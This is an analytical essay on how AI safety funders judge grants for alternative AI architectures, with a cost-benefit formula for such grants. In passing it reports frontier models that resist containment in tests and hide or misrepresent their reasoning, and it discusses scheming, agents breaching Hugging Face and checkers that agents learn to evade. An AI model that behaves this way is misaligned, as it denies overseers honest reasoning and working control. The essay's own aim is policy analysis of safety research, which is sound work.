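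## How funders have treated such proposals

People who propose new architectures often say that safety funders reject their proposals as capabilities research. Some funders do have this concern, but the largest safety funder gave other reasons when it set a high bar for new architectures in 2025. Donors who want to restrict AI have nonetheless funded Scientist AI.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

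Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research in 21 areas. Staff put a star beside their eight favourite areas and a dagger beside three where proposals would face a high bar. They advised anyone with a choice of topic to avoid those three.

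Two of the three headings marked with a dagger are relevant here. "More transparent architectures" covered language models designed to be readable, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" could cover an entirely new way of building AI.

Open Philanthropy considered work on transparent architectures promising in the abstract, but said its appeal had long been "out of proportion to its tractability" and that staff might be unable to tell a useful proposal from one that missed the point. It said moonshots had failed to make clear progress, especially on computing efficiency, and that staff might also lack the expertise to judge them.

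Neither of these is the capabilities objection. The third dagger makes this clearer, because it went to "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", which mostly means paying people to think and write about how AI could go wrong. Such writing is unlikely to speed up AI, yet Open Philanthropy justified the high bar in almost the same words it used for transparent architectures. It also said it would prefer moonshots with some chance of matching current language models in computing efficiency, which it probably wouldn't have done if its main fear was that a new design would work too well.

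Evaluators may have had worries that they did not publish, and a high bar does not show how many proposals failed to meet it. The stated reasons could also hurt an applicant as much as the capabilities objection would have. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew, and they would find a new architecture from an unknown team hardest to judge. But the remedy is different. A team accused of advancing capabilities has to show that its results would be safe to publish, whereas a team that evaluators cannot assess needs a convincing experiment and a reviewer who understands it.

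### What applicants had to show

Open Philanthropy required applicants proposing a transparent architecture to plan on eventually building a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which has 70 million weights. This was a low threshold, since Kimi K3 has 40,000 times as many. Open Philanthropy set it because a design that looks readable in a toy network can lose that advantage in one that handles language. Applicants also had to estimate how much computing power they would need to test whether the idea worked at all, and how much more to compare it with existing methods.

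They then had to test whether the new model was easier to interpret. For a small change to the transformer, they could apply an established tool to the new model and a conventional one and compare the results. For a larger change the same tool might not apply, so they could look for behaviours that were easier to explain in the new model, or try to use what they had learned for a practical purpose. Rewriting part of a network in plain language or as a logic circuit would not count on its own, since anyone can describe multiplying two matrices in words. This condition would catch proposals that treat a readable format as an understood model, which is a common weakness.

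Open Philanthropy did not require proposed designs to match the transformer's performance. It saw a trade-off between designs close to frontier models, whose lessons are more likely to transfer, and designs that differ more but might be much easier to interpret. It was open to proposals at many points between the two, including simple models meant only as stand-ins for studying more capable ones. It welcomed, but did not require, an analysis of how much harder it would be to reach frontier performance. In effect, applicants had to provide evidence on the safety bet but could leave the performance bet for later.

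Its suggestions went well beyond adjusting neurons. One was to reward a network during training for doing each computation in the earliest layer it could. The late layers would then contain only reasoning that needs many steps, which researchers could study separately. Another was to replace part of a network with written questions about the prompt. A person, or more practically a language model, would answer them, and the answers would feed into the next layer. Open Philanthropy thought this would probably cost too much to train, because a single pass through the network would require many calls to another model, and it wanted only versions that solved this problem.

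The conditions for moonshot proposals depended more on who was applying. Applicants needed a strong record in a difficult field where feedback is scarce. They had to explain how their agenda would prevent or reduce scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims until it can act on them, and show that they could test some of their ideas along the way. Open Philanthropy expected to consider planning grants of three or six months, which would pay a researcher to write a fuller proposal, consult advisers and look for co-founders. In rare cases the money could cover a small pilot. Such grants are a cheap way to investigate an idea that evaluators don't understand, but they would not pay for a model large enough to test either bet.

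A neighbouring area, "externalizing reasoning", had no dagger, although it also called for an unusual kind of model. Open Philanthropy wanted language models that are very weak when they answer at once and much stronger when they write out a long chain of thought. For example, a developer could have a frontier model insert written reasoning before each hard-to-predict word in ordinary training text, then train an extremely small model on the result. A model that can do little reasoning without writing it down has less room to form plans that nobody can read. Applicants had to take this approach further than companies already had commercial reasons to.

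The different treatment probably reflects how easy each idea is to test. Researchers can easily measure a model's scores with and without its written reasoning, but they still disagree about how to measure interpretability. Whatever the reason, Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to pay for new kinds of language model.

### The capabilities objection in a funder's own words

The clearest statement of the objection comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder that makes grants to individuals and new projects. In 2023 a potential donor publicly told its managers that they would have given the fund $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not suspected that AI safety was a front for advancing AI capabilities.

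One manager replied that nobody could promise the donation would do more good than harm, and that the most obvious way it could do harm was by advancing capabilities more than safety. The manager doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing so. The manager also thought people close to the fund's community were very likely responsible for some of the worst accelerations of the previous decade.

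A fund can still improve its odds by making many grants. The manager compared grants to coins slightly weighted towards a good result. Suppose each of 100 grants has a 60% chance of doing some good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. If the results are independent, the good grants outnumber the bad ones about 97% of the time. If all the results depend on one assumption, such as the belief that planners are easier to align than language models, the chance stays at 60%. The manager thought real grants were highly correlated, though not completely, and that a single terrible grant could outweigh all the good ones. A donor who backs five teams working on the same kind of world model therefore gets much less protection than one who backs five independent projects.

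### Who has sped up AI in the name of safety

Another manager, who worked at ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, disputed that safety research had done much of the damage. This manager argued that the overwhelming majority of people from the AI safety community who had advanced capabilities had been trying to. GPT-3 was not a side effect of alignment research, and OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately build larger and more capable models.

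The first manager largely agreed. This manager was thinking mostly of decisions about companies, such as Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg's decision to found DeepMind. Hassabis and Legg were concerned about safety, and the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, their first funder.

The ARC Evals manager also guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that contributes to it by accident. If so, $10 million spent on safety research would advance capabilities about as much as $1 million spent directly on capabilities research. AMI Labs' first funding round was about a thousand times that $1 million.

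This is a good defence of ordinary safety research, but it does little to support an architecture grant. A team trying to make its planner as good as a frontier model is aiming at capabilities, even if it has safety in mind, as DeepMind's founders did, so the tenfold discount doesn't apply. A grant to compare how easily auditors can find faults in two existing designs is much closer to the research the manager was defending.

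The managers disagreed with themselves, and to some extent with each other, about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers, developers train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions become the reward for training the model. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to convey wishes too complicated to write as a formula. It also turned language models into assistants that companies could sell.

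The ARC Evals manager said safety research had not caused the major advances, with the sole exception of applied work on RLHF. This manager thought the people who used RLHF to make language models commercially viable had not done a good thing, but that it was unclear how much the safety community had contributed beyond what would have happened anyway. The first manager considered RLHF the technical safety work most likely to have done net harm, and was also somewhat concerned about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on written principles.

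RLHF is an awkward precedent for anyone who objects only to new architectures, because it was a technique for making existing models behave better. The first manager expected alignment research on existing models to have larger capabilities side effects than other research agendas under most views of AI risk. If that is right, a funder who applied the objection consistently would also have to turn down much mainstream safety research.

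Refusing a grant can also advance capabilities. The ARC Evals manager knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a secure job with some connection to safety and could find nothing else. The manager suspected that many of the researchers the fund could not afford to support would have been less likely to join such a company if the fund had paid them.

Another participant listed more indirect ways for safety research to backfire. A safer model might encourage its developer to push capabilities further, or good safety work might prevent a small accident that would have frightened governments into acting. The participant could think of many more, but concluded that funding promising alignment research was still better than not funding it, because capabilities would otherwise almost certainly outpace alignment.

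### A thin record of refusals

None of this shows that funders routinely reject new architectures for fear of advancing capabilities. No funder appears to have published a decision to reject a named architecture for that reason.

Even the Long-Term Future Fund offers little evidence of such refusals. Its first manager had warned about some grants but thought that possibly none of the warnings concerned capabilities. They were more often about professional integrity or how an applicant treated other people. The manager evaluated few alignment grants, so others may have seen more. The manager also acknowledged that legal or public-relations problems had stopped the fund from making a few grants the manager liked, and that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants well but was working on it.

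Avoiding capabilities work did not guarantee funding either. One reader recommended Orthogonal, an alignment research group, as unusually careful not to advance capabilities even by accident, and said it was extremely short of money.

Funders rarely explain their refusals in public, and rejected applicants have little reason to publicise them, so the absence of documented cases is weak evidence that there were none. Some applicants may well have heard the capabilities objection in private. But Open Philanthropy's published reasons and the donations to LawZero are evidence against it being the main obstacle.

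### How LawZero raised its money

LawZero began with nearly $30 million, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, which connected many of the donors with effective altruism. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) identified two of its backers as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In its June 2025 launch statement, LawZero (2025) named that organisation as Schmidt Sciences and also thanked Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but did not say how much each had given.

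Tallinn's support is the hardest to reconcile with the common claim. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, an overview of the field's donors, his priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. These priorities give him more reason than most donors to fear a new route to powerful AI, yet he funded Scientist AI. His priorities also include constructive work, such as safety specifications for AI.

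LawZero launched seven weeks after the main deadline of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, and Open Philanthropy had already contributed to it by then. The funder could therefore be sceptical of moonshots in general and still support one. Bengio had won the Turing Award and had a team of more than 15 researchers, which would largely satisfy the conditions on track record and expertise. Few applicants have anything comparable, so LawZero's success is weak evidence of how an unknown group would fare.

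The proposed use of the system probably helped too. Bloomberg described Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. A donor could support the guardrail without hoping that LawZero would build a rival to frontier models. If the capabilities objection influences funders' decisions, it should count less against a system that checks other AI than against one meant to replace it.

Later donors had additional reasons to give. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero (2025) also presented Scientist AI as useful for scientific research and drug discovery. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant but had raised more than US$35 million in total, up from US$30 million. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026)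 said would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. NVIDIA sells chips to frontier developers and would presumably sell them to LawZero's imitators too, so such a donation costs it little even if Scientist AI succeeds.

Canada's government signalled its support for LawZero before it named a sum. In The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, argued that safety research has to develop alongside capability and that Canada needs its own infrastructure for it. Canada and Germany announced joint funding on 16 September 2026. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that LawZero had secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" that amount, so it may receive less.

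The money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Solomon said the investment would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity". That motive is as much industrial as safety-related, and a government that wants its own AI industry has no reason to see better capabilities as a drawback.

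LawZero became a nonprofit partly to protect its research from market and government pressure, but two governments are now by far its largest announced source of money. They may leave its scientists alone, but they could reasonably expect a usable national product, and making a model useful may require different compromises from making it provably honest. The full C$300 million also wouldn't cover the billions of dollars that Bengio thinks it would cost to train a full-scale model from scratch. LawZero will have to show convincing results on a smaller scale before anyone is likely to fund that.

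### Money from outside the safety charities

Other unusual designs have found support from investors and from donors whose main interest is not safety. In 2023 Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, proposed "cognitive emulation", which meant building AI systems that reason in human-like steps, so that people could follow each step and know the limits of what the system could do. Conjecture raised money from technology investors, who hope for a return, so its funding shows that a design presented as safer can attract capital, but not how a charity would have judged it. Conjecture does not appear to have shown a system of this kind that competes with frontier models.

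The Astera Institute, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has supported research on brain-inspired general AI. It has also employed Byrnes, so it has paid for work on both the technology and the problem he raised in his reply to LeCun.

The Thousand Brains Project began at Numenta, the company of the inventor and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, with support from the Gates Foundation, and later became an independent nonprofit. Its software learns about an object by moving a sensor over it and recording what the sensor detects at each location. Many small modules each build a model of the object this way, then vote on what they are sensing. Published tests mostly involve recognising everyday objects, which is far from what frontier models do.

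Hawkins makes his own version of the safety bet, arguing that a machine built on the principles of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, need not inherit drives from older parts, such as the desire to survive. Byrnes's argument about instrumental convergence directly challenges this, because it applies to any machine with a goal. But the project's main purpose is to understand and reproduce how the brain learns. Like Astera's research, it is a poor test of whether safety funders reject new architectures, because its funders had other reasons to support it.

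### Where the money goes in late 2026

Coefficient Giving matters more to the field than one would guess from its published calls. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, through 226 grants, and would give about $1 billion in 2026. It usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications. An architecture team may therefore go unfunded without being refused, because nobody at Coefficient Giving considered funding it.

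One of its grants gives $36 million to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Redwood is best known for research on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. This single grant for work on existing models is almost as large as the planned budget for all 21 areas in 2025.

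Coefficient Giving can also move quickly when it trusts the applicant. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner who wants to set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Staff approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. As with Bengio, an exceptional record seems to have mattered more than a finished plan.

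The organisation now has a team that plans specifically for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives soon, which would be another difficulty for new architectures. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy noted that fundamental research can take years or decades to become useful, though it thought there might still be enough time. If powerful AI is only two or three years away, a design that needs five years of development is a poor investment even if it would eventually be safer. A funder could reject it for that reason without any concern about capabilities.

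A lack of good applications may also explain some of the gaps. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving staff write that no significant project is pursuing most of the activities that could improve the outcome of advanced AI, mainly because funders receive no promising applications for them. Their examples include better model specifications and security software for AI companies. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious safety initiatives, including new research and technologies, so a team with a new design could at least try there.

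The funder's priorities may change. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a research placement with the funder's technical safety team, lists drafting a section of a future call among the possible tasks. That task involves reviewing the literature and consulting outside experts, which is roughly what evaluators who doubted their own expertise would need to do. A researcher who wants the dagger removed has a better chance of persuading the team while it is drafting the next call than after publication.

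Schmidt Sciences is even less likely to raise the capabilities objection. Its wider AI programme focuses more on beneficial uses and accelerating capabilities than on safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. In 2025 it gave about $10 million to AI safety through 27 grants. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered funding for work on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI systems. Smaller projects could receive up to $1 million and larger ones $1 million to $5 million or more, each lasting one to three years. A comparison between a new design and a frontier model could fit that description, but a team that wanted only to improve its own world model would have trouble showing that its work did.

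The British government's Alignment Project, a fund that the AI Security Institute launched in 2025, also does not centre on architectures. It groups much of the research it wants by discipline, including complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. Someone with a mathematical result about a safer planner or a new method of oversight could apply, but the fund was not designed to pay for training a competitor to frontier models. ARIA, the other British funder in this area, cancelled its largest machine-learning grant because it expected companies to develop much of the technology anyway, again not out of fear of advancing capabilities.

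Some funders' wealth is tied to AI, which raises a further problem. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecast that the foundation would give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Stan expected the next wave of safety money to depend on AI companies' stock-market listings, and Anthropic had gone public by the time Chen published in late November.

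This does not show that any of these donors avoids alternatives to protect an investment, and Tallinn's and Open Philanthropy's gifts to LawZero count against the idea. The greater concern is timing, because if language models stopped improving, AI shares would probably fall and much of the safety budget would be lost just when developers had more reason to look at other designs. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter, because safety money would be worth much less if AI had slowed down. That may be true of most safety work, but the reverse is closer to the truth for a new architecture, because the performance bet would be easiest to win then.

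## When a grant would help and when it would harm

Whether an architecture grant does good depends on the performance bet, the safety bet, what developers do with the result, and what would have happened without the money. A short formula combines these factors.

### A formula for the two bets

Suppose a grant raises the chance that an alternative design becomes competitive by d. Let q be the chance that such a design is safer than the mainstream one, and a the chance that developers then adopt it. B is the benefit if they do. H is the harm if the design turns out not to be safer, whether from faster AI progress or from one more kind of powerful system that people have to learn to oversee. Before subtracting its cost, the grant is worth

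d [ q a B − (1 − q) H ].

The performance bet determines d, which makes the result larger or smaller but can't turn harm into good. The sign depends mainly on the safety bet. The grant breaks even at

q = H / (aB + H).

If a = 0.5, B = 10 and H = 2, the break-even point is 2/7, so a donor who gives the safety bet less than about a 29% chance should not make the grant, even if it cost nothing. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them.

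The formula assumes that a safer design does no harm, which may be too generous. If developers decline to adopt it, they can still copy whatever made it perform well. Faster progress might also do harm however safe the design is, by leaving governments less time to prepare. The table shows the value in the brackets under each assumption about when the harm occurs:

| Chance the design is safer (q) | Harm only if it is not safer | Harm unless it is safer and adopted | Harm in every case |
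|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.3 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Break-even q | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

If the harm occurs in every case, the grant does net harm when adoption (a) is below 0.2, even if the design is certain to be safer.

To compare the result with a grant's cost, suppose each unit stands for $1 billion worth of good and only an unsafe design does harm. At q = 0.5, a $5 million grant has to raise the chance of a competitive design by a third of a percentage point to pay for itself. At q = 0.3, it has to raise that chance by five percentage points, which is a large effect for a grant of that size.

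If d is small, one more team hardly changes the chance that a competitive design appears, so its benefit is as negligible as its harm. Advocates of safety start-ups sometimes imply this by arguing that any capabilities side effect would be negligible because so many people already work on making AI more capable.

### Whether developers would switch

In 2025 Abram Demski, who studies the mathematical theory of agents, argued online for developing a safer technology that frontier companies could switch to, because a company with an alternative would lose less by taking signs of misalignment seriously. He was open to anything from small changes to current models to an entirely new theory. To make the case for an alternative, a team would build a system that does better on several existing demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, without training it specifically to pass them.

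Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it would be very hard to make such a design competitive enough, and had hopes for other approaches that seemed useful and more achievable. Greenblatt did not assume that powerful AI would be a simple extension of current methods, but doubted that anyone could steer it towards something quite different and safer. Another participant thought it at least 80% likely that language models with added software or related breakthroughs would reach general intelligence within about five years, which would make starting from scratch close to impossible.

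Greenblatt's doubt is mostly about d, while Demski's argument is mostly about a, the chance that developers would adopt a new design. That chance can change quickly. It might be 5% in a quiet year, which puts the break-even q at 0.8, and 60% after a serious accident, which lowers the break-even q to 0.25. An alternative could therefore be worth having in reserve even if no company wants it today, but only if it is nearly ready when the accident happens.

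One participant asked whether society had ever deliberately replaced a harmful technology with a safer but less competitive one built on different principles. They considered solar power the best candidate but were unconvinced, because it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy and nobody had shown that policy, rather than ordinary market forces, had made it competitive. Another participant replied that renewables had reached about 40% in the European Union, but that figure was for electricity, which is only part of energy use.

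Solar power spread because governments subsidised panels for decades while they were expensive, and manufacturers cut costs as they made more of them. A donor can fund a laboratory, but can't subsidise frontier companies to use a costlier AI design for twenty years.

Stable explosives are a more hopeful example. Early armies and miners used explosives that could go off by accident, and chemists later found ones that were both effective and stable. Buyers wanted these because unstable explosives kill the people who carry them, but much of the harm from AI could fall on people who are not customers. The example also supports modifying what exists, since dynamite is nitroglycerin soaked into a porous material. The participant who offered the comparison said its main limit is that chemists could keep experimenting after an explosion, whereas a bad enough failure with AI might leave no chance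 to try again.

Plastic billiard balls replaced ivory ones largely because they were cheaper. Developers took up hybrid attention for much the same reason, so they would adopt a safer design that also saved money without outside pressure. If it cost more, regulation would be its best chance of adoption. Governments phased out leaded petrol and ozone-depleting refrigerants once the harm was clear, and a working substitute makes such a rule easier to pass. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the European Union's AI Office was due in August to become the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI. But a regulator can't favour a safer design until somebody can show by measurement that it is safer.

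Demand from the companies may be rising. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates and reports that many employees no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. The sources describe models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that hide or misrepresent their reasoning. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models.

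If a company can't release its best model, it has a commercial reason to want an alternative design, and that design only has to compete with the best model the company can release. But Mills describes debates about keeping models internal or ending training, not about changing the design, and employees told her they fear that executives will choose profit over safety. A company could also keep using an unreleased model for its own research. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so an alternative that solved only the problem of public release would leave much of the danger in place.

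Competition also discourages a company from switching alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the stock-market filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. In his reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. A company with that plan is unlikely to accept a design that sets its research back by a year. Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in computing commitments would be less of an obstacle, as long as the new design ran on the same chips.

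### How much time is left

Forecasts in late 2026 differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two researchers how likely it is that AI will improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said above 50%. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind said around 20%, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

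Short timelines can turn a modestly good grant into a harmful one. Suppose a team needs until the end of 2028 to finish a safer design. It has about an 80% chance of finishing in time on Erdil's forecast, and less than an even chance on Kokotajlo's. Lateness could reduce the grant's benefit more than its harm, because companies could copy a useful component long before the team completes a whole system with its safeguards. If lateness reduces only the benefit, the break-even q rises from 0.29 to 0.33 on Erdil's forecast, and to at least 0.44 on Kokotajlo's. If it reduced the benefit and the harm equally, it would only make the grant less important.

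AI is also speeding up the development of new designs. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. He also describes AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years sooner from ideas already in circulation. AI systems are good at persistently combining known ideas, so frontier companies may soon find new architectures without donors' help.

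The same tools could help a small safety team. In the 2025 exchange, one participant argued that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme is useful, because people could later give it to AIs doing research, which would otherwise rely more on their own judgement about what to pursue. This is a good reason to pay someone to write down what a safe design must achieve and why earlier attempts failed, but a weaker reason to pay for engineering that an AI may redo in a week.

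A slowdown in frontier AI would help alternative architectures catch up. But Christiano wants companies to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready, and a more capable architecture would count as such progress. A donor who supports a pause should ask what a grant recipient would do during one.

### What donors can afford

The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. An older Epoch AI estimate had costs growing 2.4-fold a year and the largest runs passing $1 billion by 2027. But the final run is a small part of what companies spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in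 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs for released models. The share was about 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on finding out what works, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

A new architecture would need more of this exploration than a familiar one. If the final run cost $500 million and made up a tenth of the total, a donor would need $5 billion.

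Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving was on track in September to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about 18 days, judging by the annual rate of close to $40 billion in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Smith also gives an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI share listings could add around $40 billion a year to philanthropy. Donors might then be able to afford one attempt at a frontier model, but it would take an eighth of a year's new money for all causes, including global health.

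Private money limits what a grant can add to world models. Suppose the $2.64 billion that AMI Labs and World Labs raised in 2026 increases the chance of a competitive world model by ten percentage points, and that a donor's dollars are as effective as an investor's. A further $10 million then adds about 0.04 points. At $1 billion a unit, that is worth about $600,000 if q = 0.5 and does about $500,000 of harm if q = 0.1. A grant like this is more likely to waste money than to do serious damage. The same $10 million could change much more for a design that no investor supports, so judging q well matters more there.

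A team that succeeds may not keep its lead for long. Denain and Wu suggest that a company could learn what works from others and reproduce it for a fraction of the cost, though their figures for the two Chinese companies don't establish how often this happens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If a donor's team spent $5 billion to show that a design works, a rival might need to spend little more than the final $500 million, and could leave out any safeguard that slowed the system down.

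### Finding out before building

The formula treats q as a guess that the donor has to live with, but a donor can often pay to improve it. Suppose q is 0.25, a little below the original break-even point. Paying for development at once gives −0.25 in the brackets. Now suppose a test passes 80% of designs that are safer and 20% of those that are not, and the donor pays for development only after a pass. The value becomes

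0.25 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.75 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.7,

where 5 is aB. An imperfect test has turned a bad bet into a good one, as long as the donor really does stop after a failure. Teams rarely volunteer to close their own projects, so the agreement should state the stopping result in advance, pay in instalments, and give the decision to someone outside the team.

**Theory** can test the safety bet by showing that a design would stay safe as it becomes more capable, or by finding the assumption that the whole argument depends on. A grant might pay one person to work out whether LawZero's bound on dangerous Predictors still holds when the network's errors are correlated. The donor should stop funding the work if, after a year, the argument still depends on a quantity that no experiment could estimate. AI systems can now produce many of the proofs, so the money should go to people who are good at choosing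 realistic assumptions.

Publishing a safety proof usually does little harm, and critics need to see it. Publishing a theory of how to learn more efficiently is riskier, because it could improve any company's models. One researcher in the 2025 exchange declined to discuss practical versions of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents should reason under deep uncertainty, because publishing them might be dangerous. Before work starts, the donor and researcher should agree on who will review potentially dangerous results.

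Small prototypes can test both bets, but only at small scale, so the trend across sizes is more informative than any one result. Suppose auditors find 30 percentage points more planted faults in the new design than in an ordinary model at 10 million weights, 20 points more at 100 million, and 10 points more at a billion. If the trend continued, the advantage would vanish at 10 billion weights, far below the frontier, and the donor should stop funding the design. With a planner, the donor should watch for harm that rises as the search gets wider. The donor should never release the next instalment on better benchmark scores alone, because they bring the harmful outcome closer without making the good one more likely.

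Publication is most awkward here because the details another team needs to repeat the safety test may also let a company copy the performance gain. The team could publish its safety measurements and negative results immediately, but share the training recipe with a few independent testers first. If the prototype turns out to be much more efficient than expected, the team should find out whether the safety result holds before it announces the efficiency gain.

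**Independent safety tests of privately funded world models** address the safety bet directly and hardly affect d, because investors are paying for performance. They are also cheap. Founders Pledge made three grants for independent AI evaluation in the first half of 2026, of $63,000, $200,000 and $500,000. The largest went to a team at FAR.AI, a safety research group that had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused when asked outright. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

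Tests like these can also make developers more willing to adopt a design that passes. Suppose investors have a 20% chance of producing a competitive world model whatever donors do, that q is 0.25, and that good evidence raises a from 0.5 to 0.6. The gain is

0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05,

or $50 million at $1 billion a unit. The donor adds almost nothing to the harm, because the model would exist anyway. Such a project should end if the developer refuses the access that the test requires, or if a properly sized comparison finds no safety advantage over ordinary models. Testers should publish their results and general methods but keep some test cases private, so that developers can't train a model to pass them. They should also give the developer time to fix a dangerous weakness before describing it in detail.

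**Checkers for existing agents** test an easier version of the performance bet. Companies already use their own models as monitors, so a donor should judge a checker by what it adds to those monitors. Suppose the existing monitor and the new checker each miss 5% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, the second check adds nothing. A donor should stop funding a checker if it catches few harmful actions that an ordinary monitor of equal cost would miss, or if it blocks so much harmless work that companies would switch it off.

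A successful checker might reassure companies enough to release models they are now holding back, so one that works only against careless agents could do net harm. Publishing error rates, including the rate against agents trained to evade the checker, would make false confidence less likely. The checker's weights and the exact actions it misses should go only to the companies and testers that need them, because an attacker could use them to search for ways to evade it.

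**Full-scale training** is mainly a test of the performance bet. Because it has the largest d, it does the most harm if the donor is wrong about q. A donor shouldn't contribute until smaller models have shown a safety advantage that holds as model size increases, and at least one major developer or government has said what result would persuade it to adopt the design. Testers should repeat the safety measurements at fixed points during training, and the run should stop if the advantage disappears, even if the model's abilities are still improving on schedule.

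Secrecy would only partly protect such a project. Once a team announces that an unfamiliar design matches frontier models, rivals know the approach is worth their money, even without the details. If the team also releases the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the team cannot recall the copies. Before paying for the run, when it can still withdraw, the donor would therefore have to decide how much to disclose.
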